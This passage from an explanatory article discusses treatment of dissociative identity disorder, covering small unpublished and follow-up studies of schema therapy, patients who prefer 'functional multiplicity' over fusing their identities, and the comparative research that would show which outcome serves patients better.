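In the first study of ten patients, six of the eight with follow-up results no longer met the criteria for DID. That is impressive for such a severe disorder, but the study had no comparison group and was still unpublished when Bachrach and Huntjens described it in 2025. Huntjens also led the study, just as Brand helped to create Finding Solid Ground. Brand and eight co-authors had already criticised the approach in *Cautions and concerns about Huntjens et al.'s Schema Therapy* (2019). A second study, with 32 patients, should give a better idea of how well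 the approach works.

Patients can stop meeting the criteria for DID without fusing their identities. Bachrach and Huntjens describe five patients who had a short course of therapy that taught them to handle emotions but didn't aim to merge their identities. Six months later, none met the criteria. They still experienced different personality states, but now thought of them as aspects of themselves. If larger studies find the same, patients may not have to choose between fusing their identities and living as a team of separate selves.

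### Patients who don't want to merge

Some people with DID would choose "functional multiplicity" over merging. They use the term to mean living as several selves who cooperate well enough to manage daily life. *Functional Multiplicity vs Integration*, an article by the Stronghold System on the website Power to the Plurals, responds to the six-year follow-up. The phrase "12.8% times two" in its subtitle refers to the two groups of five patients who finished treatment successfully.

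A patient can reasonably want to keep her identities separate. If she has relied on them since childhood, she may feel that she is being asked to let her closest companions die. The ISSTD guidelines list reasons patients don't reach final fusion, including stress, old age and lack of money, but also "narcissistic investment" in the identities. A patient who values her identities and manages well may fairly object when her preference is described as a symptom.

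A community that welcomes people as several selves may relieve their loneliness, but clinicians reasonably worry that it may also give members reasons to keep their identities distinct, especially if their friends know each identity by name. Someone who believes that another self holds her memories may go on avoiding those memories. Neither her wish to stay several nor a therapist's preference for fusion shows which would be better for her.

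To find out, researchers would need to follow patients whose parts fused and patients whose parts cooperate without fusing, and compare their memory gaps, relapses and life satisfaction. They would also have to contact the patients themselves, which the six-year follow-up didn't do.
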